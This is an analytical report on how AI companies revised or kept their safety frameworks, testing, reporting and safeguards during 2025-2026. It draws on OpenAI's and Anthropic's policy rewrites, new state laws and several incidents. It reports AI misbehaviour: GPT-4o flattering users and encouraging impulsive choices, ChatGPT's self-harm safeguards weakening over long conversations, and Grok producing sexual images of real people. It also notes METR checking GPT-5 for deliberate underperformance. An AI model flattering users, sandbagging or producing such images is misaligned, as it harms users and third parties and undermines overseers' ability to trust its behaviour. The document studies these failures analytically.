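OpenAI replaced its framework on 15 April 2025, two months after warning that its models were close to helping novices make biological weapons. The clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to rivals was one of many changes.

| Subject | Framework of 2023 | Framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A tracked risk with its own thresholds | Outside the framework; OpenAI relies on rules for use, its guidelines for model behaviour and investigations of misuse |
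| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions trained further for a particular kind of misuse | No such requirement |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties will audit the evaluations | Third-party review if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked along with biological and chemical weapons | A "research category", for risks that OpenAI is still studying |
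| Condition for release | Safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Reports on safeguards | No separate report | A Safeguards Report, which the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews |
| Models that act against their developer's wishes | One sentence | A section on safeguards, including for models used inside the company |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents these changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Because OpenAI expected to update its models more often, it also planned to combine frequent automated tests with occasional deeper studies by experts.

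Critics thought OpenAI was giving up promises it found inconvenient. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took the rival clause as a sign that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered it a mistake to downgrade persuasion just as language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation disagreed. He thought persuasion was hard to measure before release and that usage rules were a reasonable way to deal with it.

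Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was glad overall that the company had updated the framework but objected to the loss of the tests on fine-tuned models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that OpenAI had never kept either its promise to run those tests or its promise on independent audits. If that is right, dropping the promises changed little in practice, but outsiders lost two specific commitments they could hold the company to. OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss for misuse four months after the update, though its framework no longer required it.

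Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. That limit applied only to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than their description suggests. But "medium" was a defined level, while "sufficiently minimize" leaves OpenAI to decide how much protection is enough.

The old method of checking safeguards was also poor. OpenAI had planned to repeat its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. A model can pass such a test by refusing plain questions and still answer them when jailbroken. Under the new framework, OpenAI judges safeguards by how well they resist attack, which is a better measure even without a pass mark.

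For biology, OpenAI kept the threshold for help to novices about the same and raised the one for help to experts. It now measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline like Anthropic's. Under the old framework, a model also counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In the wording METR quotes, such help now counts only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous". OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need.

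Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their systems approached it. OpenAI did this with persuasion and, in part, with biological help for experts, but not with its rule on biological help for novices, which it applied to ChatGPT agent three months later.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

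Anthropic retreated further because it had promised more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the policy in force during 2025, Anthropic again pledged "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

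Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will try to follow the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its significant lead.
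- **All the relevant competitors have strong safeguards.** Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic made no promise to delay in a close race with careless rivals, the case it was most worried about. Its two promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by how much they could speed up research. For now, the definition covers only AI research, so a model could be very dangerous in biology without triggering either promise.

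Anthropic added duties to publish its safety goals and explain its decisions. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out part of this reasoning claim by claim and lists limitations.

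The Risk Reports also replaced the rival-adjustment clause. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and justifies its decisions partly by marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. A report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. This requires more disclosure than the old clause did, but the old clause was an exception to a firm rule, and the new policy has no such rule.

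### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The US government had moved slowly on safety and prioritized competitiveness. Some of the protections planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to provide alone. RAND had described its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

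The last reason was that the evidence of risk was ambiguous, and Anthropic used biology as its example. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time one produced results. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but results this ambiguous were unlikely to persuade many of them.

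Anthropic has also cited competition in its public statements. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement cited in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Developers rarely give such direct evidence that their rivals affected a safety commitment.

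Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, made a different argument, that the threat of a costly pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, a strict rule can make a company less honest about whether the rule applies. A softer rule removes some of that temptation, but it also gives outsiders much less reason to care whether it applies.

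Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She argued that the pledge failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that two analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted this in July 2024. They expected companies to discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its word.

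An insider's defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This answers the charge of a breach, since Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, but not the objection that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew the promise before facing that situation, so it is unknown whether the company would have kept it.

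Anthropic has since taken a small step back toward its earlier position. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and by July the policy stated that it "would strongly consider" doing so even where no commitment applied. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company then did something similar to a pause by postponing the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the protection of its weights and its standards for keeping models aligned with their developers' intentions.

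Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this delay a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and they rose 8% around the time of the announcement. One day's price movement is weak evidence, but it gives no clear sign that investors objected to the delay. The delay shows that Anthropic can still pause without a pledge to do so. Anthropic set the length and conditions itself, and nobody outside the company could have required either.

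### The biological protections after the rewrite

Anthropic retained its commitment to protect against biological misuse. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do, for models that could significantly help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Its filters must be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, and it must keep up the vetting, attack testing and bug bounties that support them. Anthropic left this commitment unchanged through version 3.4.

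Anthropic reported that it had been able to put these protections in place alone and "at reasonable costs", which probably explains why it kept them but dropped the pledge to pause. Its filters already worked and were becoming cheaper to run. The pledge mostly concerned later levels of danger, for which safeguards would be far more expensive or did not yet exist.

The company has also continued to test its chemical and biological filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding jailbreaks in them at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic set this goal itself and judged in October 2026 that it had met it, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

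Anthropic's security commitment became vaguer. The previous policy named the groups, such as criminal gangs, that Anthropic had to keep away from its weights. In the new one, Anthropic promises "a number of noteworthy security controls" as part of the ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic" theft at this level of danger, a lower standard than it had set for itself. It did promise that its own measures would be equally strong or stronger over time, so the change may affect only how easily outsiders can check them.

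Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The February version covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that helped an expert team a great deal without replacing such a specialist might have met the February threshold but not the May one. Under both versions, Anthropic would respond by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request.

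### Laws that bind developers to their frameworks

While companies were loosening some of their promises, lawmakers were giving published frameworks legal force.

| Law or code | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached | The underlying duties in the EU's AI Act apply from 2 August 2025; under the act's original timetable, the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
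| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | 1 January 2027 |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The most important part of the California law is that companies must "comply" with their own safety policies. Before 2026, a company that broke its policy faced bad publicity. In California it can now also be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Gallagher considered this too small to deter anyone. She cites annual revenue of nearly $20 billion for Anthropic, and at that rate the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes.

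Because SB 53 binds companies to what they write, it also gives them a reason to write less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found this framework much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the most serious risks and deal with legal definitions elsewhere. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's most detailed promises remain voluntary, and the compliance framework gives regulators less to enforce.

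The EU code leaves it partly unclear whether companies may use the rival-adjustment clauses. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing companies to consider open-weight models when deciding how well to guard their own weights. They found it less clear whether a company could use a rival's weak filters to justify weakening its own.

Nobody outside the companies has an established role in deciding whether they have followed their frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misbehavior by the model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear.

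Google faced a similar dispute that month over an update to Deep Think. Google's framework calls for new tests after a material increase in performance, and the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first cited its tests of the older model, then added that it had run more.

Both disputes concern the kind of compliance that SB 53 now requires. As of November 2026, however, no regulator was known to have penalised a developer under these laws for breaking its framework. The New York act had not yet taken effect, and the Commission's enforcement powers were three months old.

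The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, later shared a draft federal bill that would also have replaced much of the states' legislation. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the draft would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei defended the company's wider record by listing steps it had taken against its own interests, including its support for SB 53 and its aggressive filtering of biological requests.

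## Which protections weakened first, and what explains the order?

Testing and public reporting, which protect both customers and outsiders, weakened first in 2025. OpenAI's control over flattery in ChatGPT, which protects customers, failed within the same few weeks. Biological safeguards, which mostly protect outsiders, grew stronger from May. Protections for outsiders therefore did not clearly weaken first.

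This order fits Dafoe's broader idea, that companies neglect whatever does not help them win, better than the narrower prediction about third parties. But his idea does not explain the biological filters, which did not obviously help anyone win either.

### The order of events

The table groups protections by who benefits most from them. "Suspected" means the timing or a plausible motive suggests that competition caused the change, but no document or witness links the two.

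| Who benefits | Date (2025 unless stated) | Protection | What happened | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 12 February | OpenAI's rules on self-harm | Disputed: no longer on the list of banned content, but the ban on encouraging it stayed | Alleged in court |
| Users | 24–28 April | OpenAI's control over flattery in GPT-4o | Weakened, then restored | Suspected |
| Users | 17 July | Customer protections in ChatGPT agent | Mixed: worse than Operator on two measures, better on one | None known |
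| Users | By November | Privacy of customers' chats at Anthropic | Weakened: Anthropic trains on them by default | None known |
| Users | September–December | OpenAI's protections for distressed and young users | Grew | Grew despite it |
| The developer, and outsiders too | 14 May | Anthropic's promise about theft by insiders | Weakened on paper | None known |
| The developer, and outsiders too | 22 May | Anthropic's controls on its model weights | Grew | Grew despite it |
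| Outsiders | February and April | Promises at Google DeepMind and OpenAI that did not depend on rivals | Weakened on paper by rival-adjustment clauses | Stated in the clauses |
| Outsiders | 15 April | OpenAI's checks for persuasion | Weakened: removed from its framework | Suspected |
| Outsiders | May–August | Biological safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Grew | Grew despite it |
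| Outsiders | 9 July–20 August | Biological filters at xAI | Missing or rudimentary, then grew | Suspected |
| Outsiders | By June 2026 | Grok's limits on sexual images of real people | Failed | Suspected |
| Everyone | 25 March–16 April | Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late | Suspected |
| Everyone | Reported 11 April | OpenAI's time for safety tests | Cut, according to people involved | Blamed by those people |
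| Everyone | 14 April | OpenAI's report on GPT-4.1 | Missing | Suspected |
| Everyone | 9 July–20 August | xAI's report on Grok 4 | Late | Suspected |
| Everyone | By August | Outside testing of GPT-5 | Grew | Grew despite it |
| Everyone | By November | Anthropic's uplift trials | Missing from its latest round of tests | None known |

Four of OpenAI's lapses became known between 11 and 28 April, just after the run of rival releases that ended with Llama 4. One would expect this timing if competition were the cause, but OpenAI was also changing a great deal in those weeks, and a company that makes more changes will make more mistakes whether or not it has rivals.

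Expert grades from December 2025 are also evidence against the prediction. The Future of Life Institute graded companies separately on risk assessment and on "current harms", which covers standard safety benchmarks, watermarking and user privacy. All three leading companies did better on risk assessment: Anthropic scored B against C+, OpenAI B against C-, and Google DeepMind C+ against C. If companies neglected strangers before customers, one might expect risk assessment to have the lower grades. The comparison is rough, because some current harms fall on outsiders and the grades measure how good a protection is, not whether it has weakened.

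### Less time to test o3

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to a Financial Times investigation that Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed on 11 April. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that people involved in the tests described them as less thorough and short of resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

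A short test can miss a danger that a longer one would find. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests recalls that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Someone involved in testing o3 called the new schedule "reckless".

OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse, but the Financial Times also found that it had done this only for older, less capable models. One critic of the 2025 framework went further, claiming that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

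OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the cut, since OpenAI's testers had already examined the early version of o3 used in deep research.

METR also had little time to test o3 before its release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR used only simple software to let the model act on its own, and that METR expected more effort would have drawn out better performance. Rushed tests therefore tend to make a model look less capable than it is. This matters especially for o3, because OpenAI rated it below High in all three areas it tracked, and critics have disputed the biological rating ever since.

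People who took part in the tests said competition caused the cut, which is better evidence than most entries in the table have. But they spoke anonymously and may not have known why OpenAI's leaders set the schedule.

Outside testing then improved while the race continued. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the organisation's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR could trust the results. The evaluation concerned catastrophic loss of control, so it provides little evidence of how carefully OpenAI tested for biological misuse.

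### GPT-4.1 without a system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to an extract on AllSides (2025).

OpenAI had some grounds for this answer. The White House pledge covered only releases more powerful than the state of the art, and OpenAI already had stronger models. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than deep research in biology, as seems likely, releasing it without a system card did not conceal any new biological danger.

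But GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and OpenAI later offered it to ChatGPT users, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Outsiders therefore had a safety report on GPT-4o but, at launch, none on the model that was clearly better at programming.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. This is the main weakness in OpenAI's reply, because a company that decides which of its models are frontier models also decides when it has to publish a report.

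Competition is only a suspected cause here. OpenAI did not mention its rivals, and a system card costs little compared with training a model. The company may have wanted to save time, or it may have thought the model was unimportant for safety.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

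OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened:

1. **Training.** OpenAI trains a model to produce answers that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.
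2. **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but no test before launch measured sycophancy.
3. **A trial with users.** A small group tried the update and seemed to like it.
4. **Expert testers.** Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.
5. **The decision.** OpenAI sided with the users and launched.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and the next day started restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

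The testers lost the argument partly because of how OpenAI reviewed new models. Its safety tests, which dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, could block a launch. Its tests of the model's own misconduct, such as inventing facts or deceiving people, were mainly used to track progress. So in April 2025, protections that largely benefit outsiders could stop a release, but a protection against the model flattering customers could not, which is the opposite of what the prediction implies. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good.

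The keep-or-drop rule also assumed that customers reward companies for protecting them, which may not hold in this case. Users liked the flattering version at first, so R, the amount buyers pay for the safeguard, may have been negative. Suppose a check on flattery costs 5 to run, and the company loses 10 because customers miss the flattery. If B includes harm to users as well as to outsiders, the company keeps the check only when lawsuits and a damaged reputation would cost it at least 15. A protection that customers dislike can therefore weaken as easily as one that benefits strangers.

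A company could make this mistake even without competitors, by training its model on users' approval. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry and that fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

Later reporting suggests a closer link to competition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received from March onwards, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, their New York Times investigation found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model but was overruled.

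In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to the message told the newspaper that he said OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder connected this pressure to OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, which required very fast revenue growth.

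The message shows that OpenAI's managers saw a conflict between a safer product and a popular one, and that they worried about rivals. But it came six months after the April update, so it cannot show why OpenAI approved that update. Protections for users also continued to grow despite the pressure. In November OpenAI reported that it had expanded its pre-release checks to include tests for signs of delusion, mania and unhealthy attachment.

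OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o, despite protests from loyal users who found its successor cold. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. With so few users affected, OpenAI lost little by withdrawing it.

### The self-harm rules in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged.

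| Date | What the rules said, as quoted in the complaint |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources; do not change the subject or end the conversation |
| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content; take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm; do not encourage or enable self-harm |

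The Raines argue that the first change replaced a clear refusal with contradictory instructions to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. Their lawyer Jay Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

The wording supports only part of this. According to the complaint, the 2022 rule banned any discussion of suicide, but the text it quotes covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A person who says they are in distress may not be asking for any of that. The 2024 rule explicitly covered such conversations and required the model to offer crisis resources, which a flat refusal would not do. It also barred the model from ever ending the conversation, which is harder to defend in a case where talking longer increased the danger.

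The February 2025 revision is similarly ambiguous. The complaint concedes that the rules still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm, but argues that OpenAI knew this prohibition was ineffective. OpenAI (2025) itself named self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model could do by simply obeying its user. In a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said the revision was meant to promote customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm. The published rules alone don't show how much the revision changed ChatGPT's behaviour.

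There is better evidence that the protection failed in long conversations, whatever the rules were. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade as a conversation went on. The complaint cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The multi-turn test was newer and may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

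OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages in the teenager's conversations as self-harm content, Fortune (2025) reported, but the conversations continued. For biological threats, OpenAI had human reviewers who could ban a suspicious account. Banning a teenager in distress would hardly have been the right response, but the contrast suggests that OpenAI had a clearer plan for users who threatened strangers than for users who were themselves in danger.

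According to the complaint, which presents only one side's case, OpenAI hurried the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 because of competition "from Google and others". Windows Central reports a related claim that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run its tests. Both claims support the suspicion that competition shortened the testing, but they don't show that it led OpenAI to rewrite its rules on self-harm.

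The lawsuit may have done more for users than the market did. The family asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reported that OpenAI announced parental controls in September. OpenAI says it also worked with mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. In December OpenAI added rules for users under 18 that put their safety ahead of other goals.

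OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards for long conversations when the family first sued, so it may have already planned some of these changes. Still, the timing fits the rule. Families can identify the product that harmed a relative and sue its maker, so the company bears a larger share of the harm.

### Sexual images of real people

Limits on sexual images made with Grok protect third parties, since the people depicted need not be xAI's customers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index marked xAI down because Grok had produced such images, including some of minors. In the previous edition, xAI had already received the only F for current harms among eight companies.

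This is the clearest case in the table of a company failing to protect outsiders, but it is poor evidence about competition. A company behind its rivals, such as xAI, might hope to attract customers by restricting less, but no document or witness shows that xAI weakened its limits for that reason. Its small safety staff could explain the failure equally well.

The case is more useful for comparing two protections at the same company. By August 2025 xAI had announced filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. These filters and the limits on images both protect outsiders, so whom they protect cannot explain the difference between them. Customer demand may explain it. Very few paying customers want help with a pathogen, but some evidently want sexual images, and blocking those would lose the company some business.

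### Why biological filters spread

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help rival companies all behave responsibly: the companies trust one another, all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates, all of them suffer badly if nobody does, a company that cooperates loses little if the others do not, and a company that cheats gains little. Biological filters met at least the last three fairly well, and several explanations for their spread depend on one or another of these conditions.

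Low cost, the simplest explanation, accounts for only some of the companies' choices. It fits Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep its filters while withdrawing its pledge to pause, but it does not explain what companies neglected. A system card for GPT-4.1 or a test for flattery would almost certainly have cost less than a filter that screens every conversation, and OpenAI had neither ready at launch. The filters also cost more in May 2025 than they did later.

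Companies may have adopted and kept biological safeguards partly because their competitors had them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced such safeguards within 90 days, between 22 May and 20 August 2025. Once several companies have filters, a biologist annoyed by one company's refusals has fewer unfiltered alternatives, so each company loses fewer customers by keeping its own. However, imitation cannot explain why Anthropic went first, and OpenAI had begun work on its safeguards long before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. Imitation also doesn't explain why Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without a system card, even though system cards were already common practice among the leading developers in early 2025.

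A biological disaster could also ruin the company responsible. This would explain why Anthropic built its best filters for biology, where it saw the gravest consequences, before extending them to other weapons. But someone who stole the model weights could cause the same disaster, and fear of ruin did not lead the companies to guard equally well against theft. Google DeepMind claimed only RAND's security level 2, and Anthropic excluded many insiders from the threats it promised to guard against. Fear of ruin also did not make xAI wait for filters before releasing Grok 4.

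Scrutiny by staff and governments has a mixed record. OpenAI patched ChatGPT agent after the UK AI Security Institute tested it. But the company released o3 even though people who tested it objected to the schedule, and released the spring model even though the team responsible for tone objected to it. Employees who see a problem still need a way to make their leaders act on it.

The prospect of regulation fits only part of the pattern. In April 2025 no binding global rules on safety testing existed, as The Decoder noted, but European rules were due later that year. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, in the same period as the High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and the launch of Deep Think. But Anthropic had decided to prepare its filters after February, when the European deadline was still months away. Legal pressure should also have improved testing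 and reporting, the main subjects of the new rules, but these protections slipped most often in the spring.

Members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made disinformation tests voluntary, according to Goldman and Kahn. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework at about the same time. The code's drafters had no rival products to sell, so competition was not the only reason someone might give this risk less weight.

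OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests a sixth explanation, which fits more of the evidence than any of the others alone. Protections held up when a company had decided in advance that a particular danger could stop a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had written such rules for biological weapons in 2023, before the rush of releases in 2025. By the time the rules applied, the companies had filters good enough to launch, so following the rules was easier than changing them. OpenAI had no equivalent rule for flattery. xAI's draft policy also had no conditions for halting when the company launched Grok 4 without meaningful biological filters.

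Persuasion does not fit this explanation. OpenAI's 2023 persuasion thresholds could have blocked a release, but the company removed them in 2025. A rule made in advance protects people only while the company chooses to keep it, and a company seems more likely to keep a rule it can meet without delaying its product.

### What so few cases can establish

OpenAI appears in ten of the table's 18 rows, so the apparent industry-wide pattern may partly reflect one company. Outsiders are also more likely to learn of OpenAI's failures than of similar ones at Alibaba or Meta, because OpenAI has the most widely used chatbot and gets a lot of press attention.

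The result depends on how the cases are sorted. Protections for outsiders weakened at some point in four rows. Protections for users clearly weakened in two, with a third disputed and a fourth mixed. This slightly supports the prediction, but OpenAI's checks for persuasion could belong in either group. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, warned Goldman and Kahn that persuasion might be especially dangerous to children and to people who know little about AI, many of whom use chatbots themselves. Moving the persuasion row to the users' group would leave three clear losses in each group.

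Some harms are also easier to see than others. Users noticed the flattering model within days and posted examples of it. If a company's defences against theft had worsened in the same week, outsiders would probably not have known. A weak biological-weapons filter might have no visible effect for years, because few people try to build such weapons and fewer could succeed. The table may therefore make protections for users look more fragile than protections for outsiders only because failures that affect users are noticed sooner.

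Companies supplied much of the evidence. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is detailed and unflattering, which makes it more believable, but the company chose what to include. It published no comparable account of why it cut testing time. The people who discussed the reasons were anonymous, and people unhappy with the schedule had more reason to talk to journalists than those who thought it reasonable.

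Even a complete list of changes would not show what the companies would have done without rivals. The closest comparison is between OpenAI in 2025 and OpenAI before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it had fewer close competitors and spent six months on testing. But by 2025 the company also had automated tests, far more users and experience with several earlier models. Any of these could have shortened the tests or changed which protections its staff worried about.
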